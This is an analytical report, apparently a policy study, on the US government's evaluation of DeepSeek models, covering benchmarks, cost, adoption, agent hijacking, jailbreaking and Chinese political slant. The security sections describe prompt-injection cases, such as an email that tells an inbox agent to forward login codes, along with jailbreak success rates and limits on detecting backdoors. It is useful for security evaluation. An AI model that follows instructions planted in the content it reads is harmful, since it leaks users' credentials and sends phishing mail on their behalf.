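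Others have described the plan in stronger terms than its own. NIST later wrote that it "directs" CAISI to conduct research and publish evaluations of Chinese models, and left out "as appropriate". CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* also uses "directs". The difference may have been small in practice, since CAISI belongs to a department the president controls and Lutnick's statement, which is closer to an order than the plan is, had already assigned it most of the work.

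The administration acted faster on the AI Action Plan's recommendation that the government buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". CSET notes that the president issued an executive order on this the day the plan was released. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed the section on national-security testing but thought the plan's value would depend on later orders and on what the agencies did.

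The White House plan also recommends restrictions that do not depend on test results. To protect US AI infrastructure, it recommends building the country's AI computing systems on American products and keeping adversaries' software and hardware out of the energy and telecommunications networks that support them.

### Whether to measure before restricting

After banning DeepSeek, the Energy Department let two of its national laboratories study the model. Bridget Carper, one of the department's deputy chief information officers, said "there's value in testing the open models" and in finding out how they compare. FedScoop reported in *Department of Energy national labs studied DeepSeek, and 'positives' may be approved* that the department might approve some elements of the model as a result.

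An agency hardly needs to test DeepSeek's app, because the company's privacy policy already shows where users' text goes. But the policy doesn't cover how well the downloaded model writes code, how easily an attacker can hijack an agent built on it, or how often it repeats the Chinese Communist Party's line. If tests found only small weaknesses in these areas, a ban on the weights would deprive researchers of a cheap and capable model for little benefit. Large weaknesses would give the government grounds to warn private companies too, which the device bans did not do.

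Testing takes time, though, and Pentagon staff were using DeepSeek within days of its release. An agency can easily block an app and unblock it later, so it makes sense to restrict first where confidential data is involved, and to test before making the restriction permanent. The House's "under review" notice fits that approach, but the No Adversarial AI Act fits it less well because models go on its list based on their origin.

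The way the administration set up the tests is also open to objection. It named China as the rival before CAISI had published any evaluation of a Chinese model, and it recommended the talking-points test for Chinese models only. Lutnick wanted American AI to lead the world, and when CAISI released its first results in September, he declared that "American AI dominates". Staff who work for him may feel some pressure to produce similar findings.

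The tests can still be useful. CAISI had good reason to look for political slant in Chinese models in particular, since Chinese rules require AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values". The White House also wanted CAISI to test American models for national-security risks, in partnership with their developers. The choice of questions and comparison models can determine a test's result, though the choice of whom to test does not. If CAISI put its political questions only to Chinese models, nobody could tell whether their answers were unusual.

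Selective publication is harder for outsiders to detect. The words "as appropriate" allow CAISI to publish evaluations in which Chinese models do badly and withhold those in which they do well. A commitment to publish every completed evaluation, except for details that would help an attacker, would have answered much of the objection, but neither Lutnick's statement nor the plan contains one.

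## CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's capability, cost and adoption, September 2025

CAISI published its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* on 30 September 2025, ten weeks after the AI Action Plan. It was the first comprehensive assessment by a government agency of DeepSeek against the leading American models, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). CAISI concluded that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. Its evidence on performance is strong, especially for programming and hacking. The cost result depends on which American model and which prices one compares. The best-known adoption figure counts downloads, which are a poor measure of how much people use a model.

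### The models and how CAISI ran them

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models: R1 from January, its May update, R1-0528, and V3.1 from August. Fortune (2025) says V3.1 has 685 billion parameters and can either answer at once or reason step by step first. Earlier DeepSeek models did only one or the other. V3.1 uses only a fraction of its parameters for any one question, which keeps computing costs down.

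CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship at the time, and GPT-5-mini is a smaller, cheaper version of it. Like DeepSeek's models, gpt-oss is open-weight. CAISI included no models from Google, Meta or xAI.

CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights instead of using the company's own service. It must have used a hosted service for GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4, because their developers do not release the weights. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, is therefore wrong to write that CAISI tested all the models on locally run weights.

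This difference probably matters little for the capability scores, as long as CAISI configured DeepSeek's models correctly. NIST says that when CAISI tested a later model, DeepSeek V4, in 2026, it reproduced one of the company's own published results to rule out configuration errors. The difference matters more for speed, because response time depends partly on the host's hardware and software. Ticong reports that DeepSeek took 1.7 seconds to respond on average, against 1.2 seconds for the leading American models, but a different host might get a different result from the same weights.

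The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions or tasks. Thirteen measured performance, and the other six covered security and political content. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. Keeping a benchmark private prevents developers from training their models on its questions, but also prevents outsiders from checking the results.

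### What the tests ask a model to do

The main software test, SWE-bench Verified, uses real bug reports from open-source projects. A typical bug might be a calendar program that crashes on 29 February. The model receives the program's code and has to find and fix the fault. It passes if the edited program passes the project's own tests. In another software test, Breakpoint, the testers damage working code and the model has to repair it.

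Cybench uses tasks from hacking competitions, in which the model must break into a deliberately weak system and find hidden text. In CVE-Bench, the model attacks web applications with publicly known flaws. Security teams and criminals can both use these skills, so a model that scores low is also less useful to criminals.

The science and knowledge tests are closer to school examinations. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and MMMLU has similar questions translated into 14 languages. GPQA consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer even with a search engine. The mathematics problems come from student competitions. SMT 2025 is from a tournament at Stanford, and OTIS-AIME 2025 is a practice version of the AIME, the competition DeepSeek used to advertise R1.

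NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published in December, lists scores for six of the seven models on eight of the benchmarks. Each score is the percentage of tasks the model solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 26.7 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 16.7 |
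| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 44.6 | 25.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| MMMLU (knowledge) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 81.9 | 82.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 72.6 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 75.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 58.3 |

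### How far behind DeepSeek was

In its press release, NIST said the best American model solved "over 20%" more software and cyber tasks than V3.1, which it treated as DeepSeek's best model. Judging by the scores, this appears to be a relative figure and the bottom of a range. Opus 4 solved 22% more tasks than V3.1 on SWE-bench Verified (66.7 against 54.8), and GPT-5 solved 84% more on Cybench. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gives the range as 20% to 80%, which is consistent with these scores. MeriTalk reports only that DeepSeek fell behind by 20%, which understates the gap in hacking. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* overstates the American models' general lead by applying the 20% to 80% range to it. On MMLU-Pro, the best American model was barely one percentage point ahead.

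The "best US model" also varies by test. Opus 4 led on SWE-bench Verified and GPT-5 led on Cybench. GPT-5 still solved 15% more software tasks than V3.1, and Opus 4 solved 17% more Cybench tasks. Choosing the best American model for each test is a reasonable way to measure American developers' progress, but a company that buys one model gets a smaller advantage on some tasks than the headline figures indicate. Choosing DeepSeek's best model for each test would narrow the gap by two points at most.

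In science and mathematics, DeepSeek's standing depends on which American model it is compared with. Jack Burnham, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, writes in *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025) that DeepSeek was nearly at parity in both. This is true against Opus 4, which V3.1 beat on GPQA and on both mathematics tests in the table, but less true against GPT-5, which beat V3.1 by 14 points on OTIS-AIME, a wider margin in points than on SWE-bench Verified.

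For anyone who wants to run a model on their own servers, DeepSeek's relevant American competitor is gpt-oss. V3.1 scored higher than gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks, including a 12-point lead on SWE-bench Verified, and lower on the two hacking tests. However, gpt-oss is much smaller and needs far less hardware, so some organisations would still prefer it.

DeepSeek's models had also improved quickly. R1 solved 25.4% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, and V3.1, released seven months later, solved 54.8%. The score on Cybench rose from 16.7% to 40%. NIST's press release did not list this improvement among its key findings, although it matters a great deal to a government judging how long an American lead will last. Burnham noticed it and concluded that American export controls on chips were too weak. The scores alone cannot establish that, since they do not show which chips DeepSeek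 trained on or how well it would have done with more of them.

The software and hacking scores are less exact than they look because they depend on more than the model. To fix a bug, a model needs a program that opens files, runs commands and returns the results. According to Daily Security Review, developers' own scores tended to be higher than CAISI's, particularly in software engineering, and CAISI's researchers attributed the differences to these programs, the available tools and token budgets, differences in the test data, and chance. A token budget limits how many tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a model may use on a task, so a model that reasons at length can run out before it finishes. These factors could account for a few points, but hardly for the gap of more than 30 points on Cybench.

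### How a cheap model can cost more

DeepSeek's reputation rested partly on its low prices, but NIST stated that one American model, which Axios identifies as GPT-5-mini, cost 35% less on average than V3.1 to perform at a similar level across the 13 performance benchmarks. According to Daily Security Review, CAISI compared V3.1 with a smaller American model to match their performance, and acknowledged limits to the comparison.

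Companies that host models usually charge per million tokens, with a higher price for output than for input. The cost of solving a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses and how often it fails. Suppose model A costs $1 per million tokens, uses 500,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time. Each attempt costs 50 cents, so each solved task costs $1.25 on average. Model B costs twice as much per token but uses only 200,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time. Each attempt costs 40 cents and each solved task 80 cents, which makes B 36% cheaper per solved task despite its higher price per token.

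CAISI compared the cost of completing whole tasks, and Ticong reports that the 35% figure includes retries and tool use. She adds that V3.1 could take in only 64,000 tokens at once in these tests, so it needed extra passes over the material, which removed much of its price advantage.

Published prices from May 2026 allow a rough test of CAISI's cost finding, although they are not the ones CAISI used. LLM Stats' *DeepSeek-V3 0324 vs GPT-5 mini* (2026) lists GPT-5-mini at $0.25 per million input tokens and $2.00 per million output tokens. LLM Stats' *DeepSeek-V3.1 vs GPT-5 nano* (2026) lists V3.1 at $0.27 and $1.00. Because V3.1's output tokens are half the price, GPT-5-mini generally has to use fewer tokens to cost less overall.

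Estimating the cost also requires a record of how many tokens a real job uses. Researchers at Princeton University ran V3.1 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code. V3.1 scored 20%. Princeton's page *DeepSeek V3.1* lists the cost as $4.38, while *DeepSeek V3.1 (August 2025)* lists $12.55 for the same score, using higher token prices. If both pages describe the same run, the two totals imply that V3.1 used about 18.5 million input tokens and 0.8 million output tokens. Most of the tokens were input because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step.

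At its listed prices, GPT-5-mini would cost $6.32 for that number of tokens. Whether this is cheap depends on the price one assumes for V3.1:

| Price of V3.1 per million tokens (input / output) | V3.1's cost for the run | GPT-5-mini's cost with the same tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $0.20 / $0.80 (Princeton's lower prices) | $4.38 | 44% more than V3.1 |
| $0.27 / $1.00 (LLM Stats) | $5.85 | 8% more than V3.1 |
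| $0.60 / $1.70 (Princeton's higher prices) | $12.55 | 50% less than V3.1 |

The choice of price alone can therefore reverse the result. V3.1 has no single price, because any company can host an open-weight model and charge what it likes. At the middle price, GPT-5-mini would have to use about 40% fewer tokens than V3.1 to be 35% cheaper. A model that reasons more concisely could plausibly do that, so CAISI's figure is believable, but it would not hold for every customer.

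### Comparing V3.1 with other American models

CAISI's choice of GPT-5-mini was reasonable, because comparing costs is of little use when one model is much stronger than the other, but other choices would have produced quite different figures. GPT-5 nano, OpenAI's smallest version of GPT-5, costs $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens. LLM Stats rates it as evenly matched with V3.1, with each model ahead on two of four tests. With the token counts from Princeton's run, it would cost about a fifth as much as V3.1, a worse result for DeepSeek than CAISI's comparison. But those four tests cover science, general knowledge and mathematics, and a model that matches V3.1 on them may do much worse at repairing software.

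A cost comparison between V3.1 and GPT-5, rather than GPT-5-mini, would probably have favoured DeepSeek on many tasks, because OpenAI charged several times as much per token for GPT-5 as for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5 solved so many more Cybench tasks than V3.1 that it could cost up to 1.8 times as much per attempt without costing more per solved task. On GPQA, where the scores were closer, it could cost only about 10% more per attempt. Unless GPT-5 used far fewer tokens, V3.1 was the cheaper way to get a correct answer to a science question.

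NIST's heading for this finding was that DeepSeek models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", but the text below it describes only one U.S. model. A narrower claim would still have been useful, because a customer who wants V3.1's level of performance needs only one cheaper alternative, and GPT-5-mini seems to have been one. GPT-5-mini would not suit a customer who needs to keep data on their own servers, because OpenAI does not release its weights.

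Some press coverage exaggerated or misstated the claim. Tom's Hardware wrote that American models in general cost about 35% less. MeriTalk reported that DeepSeek cost 35% more, but if GPT-5-mini costs 65 cents where V3.1 costs a dollar, V3.1 costs 54% more. CAISI's later cost comparison, for DeepSeek V4 in 2026, favoured the Chinese model.

### Downloads and use

NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000%, or almost elevenfold, since January 2025. (Ticong gives "more than 1,000%".) The increase may look dramatic partly because downloads started from a low number, as few people outside the industry had heard of DeepSeek before R1 came out on 20 January.

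Download counts also don't show how many people rely on DeepSeek's models or what they use them for. A hospital could download R1 once and offer it to 5,000 employees, while a software company's servers might download the same files hundreds of times as they restart. Some people download a model, try it for an afternoon and never open it again. The count also leaves out everyone who uses DeepSeek's app or API. It does show that developers had become much more interested in DeepSeek.

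CAISI's second measure of adoption, the number of queries software sent to a model, is closer to actual use. Ticong reports that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to models hosted by many companies. That was about 25% more than the American open-weight model in CAISI's comparison received in its first month. But OpenRouter handles only part of the world's traffic, and most customers of OpenAI or Anthropic don't need to go through it.

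The same American model, gpt-oss, seems to have been downloaded more than DeepSeek's R1. In its December evaluation, NIST reported that a month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a tenth of the downloads that R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth of those of gpt-oss. So gpt-oss had more than twice as many downloads in its first month as R1. This helps to explain why NIST described DeepSeek as lagging in adoption but warned in the same press release about how fast Chinese models were spreading. Use of DeepSeek's models was growing quickly from a low base, but American competitors were still ahead by some measures.

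### Lutnick's statement and CAISI's caveats

Commerce Secretary Lutnick introduced the report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". He said DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" and the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". In a separate post on X, which Tom's Hardware quotes, he wrote, "Allowing our adversaries to control AI poses serious risks to our security."

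CAISI's own wording was more careful. MeriTalk quotes CAISI as saying that including models in the report does not "assert their superiority over any other model", either in general or on a specific task. CAISI also called its results preliminary and wrote that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations". The disclaimer about superiority should not carry too much weight, because government bodies often add such disclaimers when they test commercial products, and NIST's press release does rank the models. The disclaimer about methods is more informative because those limitations directly affect the cost and software results.

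Lutnick's description fits the hacking tests well, and CAISI's separate tests of hijacking and jailbreaking found even wider gaps. The description does not fit the MMLU-Pro results or the comparison between V3.1 and gpt-oss. His conclusion about "foreign AI" goes beyond the evidence, because CAISI tested three models from one Chinese company and none from France, South Korea or Japan. For Japan, "foreign AI" also includes OpenAI's models. The remark about adversaries controlling AI applies better to DeepSeek's app than to the downloaded weights that CAISI tested.

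Representative Darin LaHood told Axios that he hoped CAISI's report would win more support from both parties for his bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. His case relies mostly on the report's security findings. Burnham used the report to argue that DeepSeek's rapid progress justifies broader export controls.

### Criticism of the measurements

The most detailed criticism of the report came from Eric Hartford, who develops open models without the usual refusals and discloses this interest. *The Demonization of DeepSeek* calls the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". Much of the essay is about security and the government's motives, but Hartford also makes four objections to the measurements.

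He objects that CAISI used secret benchmarks that nobody can reproduce. That is fair for the private tests, but the eight benchmarks in the table above are public, and so are DeepSeek's weights. An independent laboratory could repeat those tests and publish its own scores for V3.1. Universities do this kind of work, as Princeton did with its run.

Hartford also writes, incorrectly, that CAISI did not compare DeepSeek with other open models; the comparison included gpt-oss, which is open. A narrower objection is valid. CAISI left out Meta's Llama and the models of the French company Mistral, and a single American open-weight model gives little basis for judging whether DeepSeek's weaknesses are typical of open models.

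He complains that CAISI alleged a higher price per token and gave no method. CAISI's claim was about the cost of reaching a given level of performance, which can be higher even if the price per token is lower, and CAISI did explain how it chose the model for comparison. His suspicion of the number is more reasonable, because the result depends heavily on the prices used.

His last objection is that CAISI counted local downloads while warning of risks to national security, and so blurred the difference between running a model locally and sending data to China. He is right that the growth in downloads does not show that more data is reaching DeepSeek. But some risks come with the weights. If a model is easy to hijack, every company that downloads it and builds an agent on it has the same problem, so the number of downloads is a relevant, if imprecise, measure of that risk.

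Tom's Hardware raised the simpler problem that DeepSeek released a newer model, V3.2-Exp, in the same week as the report. V3.1 was less than six weeks old when CAISI published its results, so CAISI had not been slow. An agency has to test new models every few months if it wants its scores to describe the ones people are using.

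## CAISI's tests of hijacking, jailbreaking and political content in DeepSeek, September 2025

The six remaining benchmarks in CAISI's September 2025 report covered security and political content. CAISI tested whether an attacker could hijack an agent running on DeepSeek's models, whether the models answered harmful requests after jailbreaking, and how often they repeated the Chinese Communist Party's claims. DeepSeek's models did far worse than the American models on the first two, which is good evidence that they have weak safeguards. On the political test, they showed a clear slant in Chinese and a much smaller one in English. None of the results shows that DeepSeek set out to harm foreign users.

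### Hijacking an agent

Suppose an office worker asks an AI agent to go through her inbox and list the meetings she has agreed to. One email, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward her login codes to an outside address. The agent passes the test if it lists the meetings and ignores the instruction. Forwarding the codes counts as a failure even if the list is perfect, and in real life she might never notice because she sees only the list.

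CAISI had earlier run similar tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to NIST, those tests used AgentDojo, an open-source testing program from researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack, and gives the agent tools to use in each. The DeepSeek tests were also simulated. NIST reports that hijacked agents sent phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money), downloaded and ran malware, and stole simulated users' login details. Scoring such a test takes little judgement because the scorer only has to check whether the agent took the harmful action, such as sending the email.

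NIST's main figure is that agents based on R1-0528 were, on average, 12 times more likely than the American "frontier" models to follow malicious instructions. The press release leaves out the two rates behind that ratio. No rate can exceed 100%, so the American average cannot have been above about 8%. Press accounts of the report give rates for two of the attacker's goals:

| Attacker's goal | DeepSeek | American models | Reported by |
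|---|---|---|---|
| Steal two-factor login codes | 37% (R1) | 4% | Ticong |
| Send phishing emails | 48% (V3.1) | 0% (leading model) | Daily Security Review |

These rates show that the factor of 12 was not just a ratio of two tiny numbers, although they don't reproduce it, because each covers a single goal and they come from different models. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions in more than a third of attempts is unsafe to connect to an inbox, regardless of how competing agents perform.

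NIST used R1-0528 for the comparison because it was DeepSeek's most secure model. This choice favoured DeepSeek, since many customers would have picked V3.1, which was newer and scored higher on most of the capability tests.

NIST's press release compares DeepSeek with "frontier" American models on hijacking and with "reference" models on jailbreaking and political content, but it does not list the models in either group. GPT-5 and Opus 4 were the obvious frontier models, while the word would fit GPT-5-mini or gpt-oss less well. If CAISI left out GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, the factor of 12 for hijacking compares DeepSeek with two companies' flagship products and does little to help a customer choose between DeepSeek and gpt-oss.

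The success rate also depends on how hard the attacker tries, as CAISI's purpose-built attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had shown. NIST later described a public competition in which attackers hijacked each of 13 frontier models at least once. The American models' low rates in September reflect the attacks CAISI used, and a more determined attacker would probably have succeeded more often.

The most likely cause of DeepSeek's result is weak engineering. A language model receives its user's request and a stranger's email as one stream of text, so developers have to train it to obey the request but not any instructions in the email. DeepSeek seems to have done this less well than its American competitors. It is hard to see what the Chinese state would gain from a weakness that any criminal can exploit and that also affects Chinese companies building agents on DeepSeek's models. Chinese models are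 not inevitably this vulnerable. In 2026, NIST found that GLM-5.2 was potentially more robust against hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated.

Hartford stresses that the report contains no evidence of backdoors or spyware in DeepSeek's weights, and NIST's key findings are consistent with that. But the lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because a hijacking test is a poor way to look for a backdoor. The tester writes the malicious instructions, while a backdoor would respond to a trigger that only its maker knows.

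Hartford also invites readers to run the weights with a network monitor and see that nothing leaves the machine. That is a fair test of a model that only writes text, but it doesn't cover an agent with access to email, which can follow a stranger's instructions to send data out.

### What 94% against 8% measures

For the jailbreaking test, CAISI sent the models "overtly malicious" requests using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, and the American reference models responded to 8%. Because the requests were clearly malicious, there was little doubt that answering them was a failure. A model that answers a more ambiguous question, such as how a poison works, has not necessarily failed, since the question might come from a nursing student.

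Ticong reports that DeepSeek's models gave detailed answers about phishing, malware and other prohibited subjects in 95% to 100% of tests, and American models in 5% to 12%. NIST's figure of 94% for DeepSeek's most secure model is just below her range, so the two accounts may be based on different sets of requests or different ways of scoring. In DeepSeek's own tests, which used other questions and attacks, R1 without its filter had also given unsafe answers at a very high rate.

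A response is not always useful to a criminal, though. If someone asks for a program that steals passwords, the model might write a general paragraph about such programs, code that doesn't run, or code that works. Ticong's phrase "detailed outputs" suggests that CAISI was looking for more than a bare "yes", but a detailed answer can still be wrong.

DeepSeek's models were also worse at hacking than the best American ones, which probably made some of their harmful answers less useful. If, for illustration, a third of DeepSeek's answers worked and two thirds of the American models' did, 100 malicious requests would produce about 31 working answers from DeepSeek and about five from the American models. The gap would still be sixfold, down from twelvefold.

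Hartford attributes the jailbreaking result to DeepSeek spending less on safety training, which is plausible, although he cites no spending figures. Ticong mentions DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a modified version that the Chinese company Huawei made with Zhejiang University. Huawei says this version blocks nearly all common threats. If that is true, further training can fix much of the problem, and DeepSeek could have done more of it before releasing the weights. DeepSeek has also published its own poor results and advised developers to add a filter, which suggests it was not trying to hide a danger in its models.

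The result matters most to organisations that offer a chatbot to the public. If a bank puts R1-0528 on its website without a filter, the model may write phishing emails for strangers. A criminal with his own server can remove the trained refusals from any open-weight model, including gpt-oss, so R1-0528's weak refusals only save him some work.

### How CAISI measured political slant

In the Diet in January, Onodera had judged DeepSeek by a single reply about the Senkaku Islands. CAISI's test was much more systematic. According to Daily Security Review, it used 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, which the models answered in their own words. The security news site iHLS reports that CAISI asked them in both English and Chinese. CAISI also tested American models on this material, so DeepSeek's answers could be compared with theirs.

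NIST concluded that DeepSeek's models "echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives" as the American reference models. In its December evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, NIST named this measure the "CCP alignment score" and defined it as the average percentage of party talking points with which a model's answers agree. NIST refers readers to the September report for the method but says it had since added questions and talking points, so scores from the two evaluations are not directly comparable.

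Axios and Ticong both describe CAISI's results as shares of responses, but if the September score worked like the December one, it is the average share of talking points repeated per answer. On a test with ten questions and five talking points for each, a model that repeats one talking point in six answers and none in the other four scores 20% on six questions and zero on four. Its average is 12%, even though six of its ten answers contain some propaganda. A model that repeats all five talking points in one answer, one in a second, and none in the other eight also scores 12%.

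Ticong reports that V3.1 scored 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2% to 3% for the American models. These figures are broadly consistent with NIST's "four times", but only if the Chinese results count:

| Language | V3.1 | American models | V3.1 as a multiple of the American score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5% | 2–3% | 1.7 to 2.5 |
| Chinese | 12% | 2–3% | 4 to 6 |
| Average of the two | 8.5% | 2–3% | 2.8 to 4.3 |

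NIST refers to DeepSeek's models in the plural, so its figure may also average in R1 and R1-0528. Either way, the ratio is high partly because the American models scored so low. A model that repeated 80% of the talking points would also repeat four times as many as one that repeated 20%, but it would be a much less reliable source on Chinese history than V3.1, which repeated about one in eight in Chinese and one in 20 in English.

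With 190 questions, chance also affects the scores. If each answer were scored only on whether it repeated the party's line, V3.1's English score would have a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, enough to bring it down to the American models' range. The margin on its Chinese score would be about five points, which would still leave it well above the American models. These margins are rough because the actual scoring was probably less simple, but they are a reason to rely more on the Chinese result than the English one.

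iHLS describes DeepSeek's behaviour as consistent across both languages, and Daily Security Review writes that the slant was not specific to one of them. Ticong's figures don't fit either description well. The slant appears in both languages, but V3.1's score in Chinese is more than twice its score in English.

### Who decides what is misleading

To score an answer, someone first has to list the party's talking points and decide which are "inaccurate and misleading". Some are clearly false, such as the claim that nobody died when the army cleared Tiananmen Square and the surrounding streets in 1989. Others depend on context. It is accurate to say in an answer about economic growth that China's economy has lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty, but giving the same fact in reply to a question about detention camps in Xinjiang is evasive.

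A person or program then has to decide whether an answer agrees with a talking point or only reports it. "Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China" correctly describes Beijing's position, while "Taiwan is part of China" adopts it. A grader who confuses the two will give a high score to a well-informed model. NIST's press release does not identify who chose the talking points or judged the answers. The American models' scores of only 2% to 3% offer some reassurance, because a grader who often made this mistake would presumably have given them high scores too.

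A model that declines to discuss Tiananmen repeats no talking points, so it would seem to score zero by NIST's definition, although most people would call the refusal censorship. This helps explain why Promptfoo's figure of 85%, from a test that The Washington Times (2025) says used 1,156 questions, was so much higher than CAISI's 12%. Promptfoo's figure includes suppressed answers, whereas CAISI's measures agreement with the party's claims. The gap therefore doesn't show that DeepSeek had improved or that one of the testers was wrong.

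Hartford complains that CAISI didn't test American models for American bias, and he is right that the test measured bias in only one direction. A model that always took the US government's side in a dispute with China could have scored close to zero. The omission is understandable because CAISI's job was to look for Chinese influence, but a low score means only that a model avoids the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. A buyer in a third country might care about both American and Chinese bias.

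### State influence and intent

State influence explains the political result much better than it explains the hijacking and jailbreaking results. A company that ignored China's "core socialist values" rules, which The Washington Times dates to 2023, would risk losing its home market. Hartford offers a milder explanation, that a model trained on Chinese data reflects Chinese perspectives, though he also mentions China's censorship laws. The two causes overlap, because the state censors much of the Chinese text a developer can collect. But American models also learn from Chinese text, and if their rate of 2% to 3% is similar when they are tested in Chinese, the text alone probably doesn't explain DeepSeek's 12%.

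The difference between languages is also some evidence that DeepSeek did not intend to mislead foreigners. A developer who wanted to influence American readers would have slanted the English answers, but DeepSeek's models show more slant in Chinese, the language of the company's domestic users and regulators. Chinese speakers in Taiwan, Singapore and the United States get the slant too, whether or not anyone intended this.

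Outside researchers had noticed the same pressure before CAISI published its results. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (June 2025) cites data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai showing that R1-0528 was the most strictly controlled version of DeepSeek up to then. The model consistently answered questions about sensitive subjects with stock replies in the style of Chinese state media. China Media Project saw a pattern of growing alignment with the government's demands.

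CAISI's later work supports the first claim more than the second. In December, NIST called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested. The model, which was also DeepSeek's most secure, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese on the enlarged set of questions. CAISI had already tested V3.1, DeepSeek's next major model, which came out three months after R1-0528, so V3.1 was less censored by CAISI's measure.

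Hartford argues that political slant is not a security vulnerability. He is mostly right for a company that uses V3.1 to repair software, because bug reports seldom involve political topics such as Taiwan. But the slant would be a serious defect for a school that uses the model to explain Asian history, or a news agency that uses it to summarise Chinese documents, even if no attacker ever exploited it.

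### Would American open-weight models do better?

Hartford believes that CAISI would have found similar weaknesses in Meta's Llama or models from the French company Mistral, because open models generally have fewer layers of protection than proprietary ones. Some evidence supports this. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), researchers at Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested eight open-weight models, including DeepSeek's V3.1, Meta's Llama 3.3, Google's Gemma 3, Microsoft's Phi-4 and the smaller version of gpt-oss. They reported "profound susceptibility" to manipulation and found that attacks spread over several messages succeeded two to ten times as often as single-message attacks.

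So American open-weight models can also be vulnerable, though perhaps not as vulnerable as DeepSeek's. A model that fails against 40% of attacks is highly vulnerable, but it is still much safer than one that fails against 94%. CAISI could have measured the difference by testing one or two more American open-weight models. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* describes an earlier Cisco comparison that included both R1 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

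The only American open-weight model CAISI included was gpt-oss. If Ticong's range of 5% to 12% covers gpt-oss, it resisted jailbreaking far better than DeepSeek's models did, and open weights alone cannot explain DeepSeek's result. Hartford calls the larger version of gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but gives no test results. Separate published scores for gpt-oss on each of CAISI's three tests would be more useful for this question than the averages in NIST's press release.

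A developer's nationality is also only a rough guide to how well its models resist attack. *Chinese open-weight AI models*, by the security company F5, gives July 2026 scores from F5's own index of resistance to jailbreaking and prompt injection, the technique used in agent hijacking. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest, at 93, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 81 and GLM-5.2 scored 47. F5 concluded that a model's provider was not a reliable indicator of its resistance. GLM-5.2's low score appears to conflict with NIST's finding that the model was potentially more robust than other Chinese models, but such rankings depend on which models and attacks the tester chooses.

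### What CAISI missed by testing the weights

CAISI's figure of 94% is probably a poor estimate of how often DeepSeek's app would answer a malicious request, because the downloaded weights lack the filter that DeepSeek uses on its own service. In the company's tests with that filter on, 4.3% of R1's answers were unsafe. That is lower than the 8% CAISI found for American models, but the figures come from different tests, so they don't show that DeepSeek's app is safer than ChatGPT.

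The comparison may also have been uneven, because three of the four American models ran on hosted services, and a company that hosts a model can screen requests and block answers. If OpenAI and Anthropic did this during the tests, CAISI was comparing DeepSeek's models alone with American models plus filters. That is reasonable for a customer choosing between downloading DeepSeek and paying for GPT-5, since it reflects what she would get, but it is less fair as a judgement of how well each company trained its models.

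The missing filter probably made DeepSeek look less censored in the tests of political content. The filter also enforces local laws, so the app is likely to be more censored than the weights. But CAISI's method showed that the slant remains after the model is downloaded, when DeepSeek can no longer filter its output. Ticong draws this conclusion, and Promptfoo had written in January that Chinese policy was "reflected even in the open-source model".

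Hartford is angry at the report, but he and CAISI largely agree on what developers should do. According to Daily Security Review, CAISI urges developers to add their own protections that operate while the model is running. Hartford advises them not to rely on any model's built-in refusals and recommends a second model that screens both requests and answers. Such a screen would work better against jailbreaking than against political slant, because a slanted account of history doesn't look like an attack.

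### Model behaviour and data location

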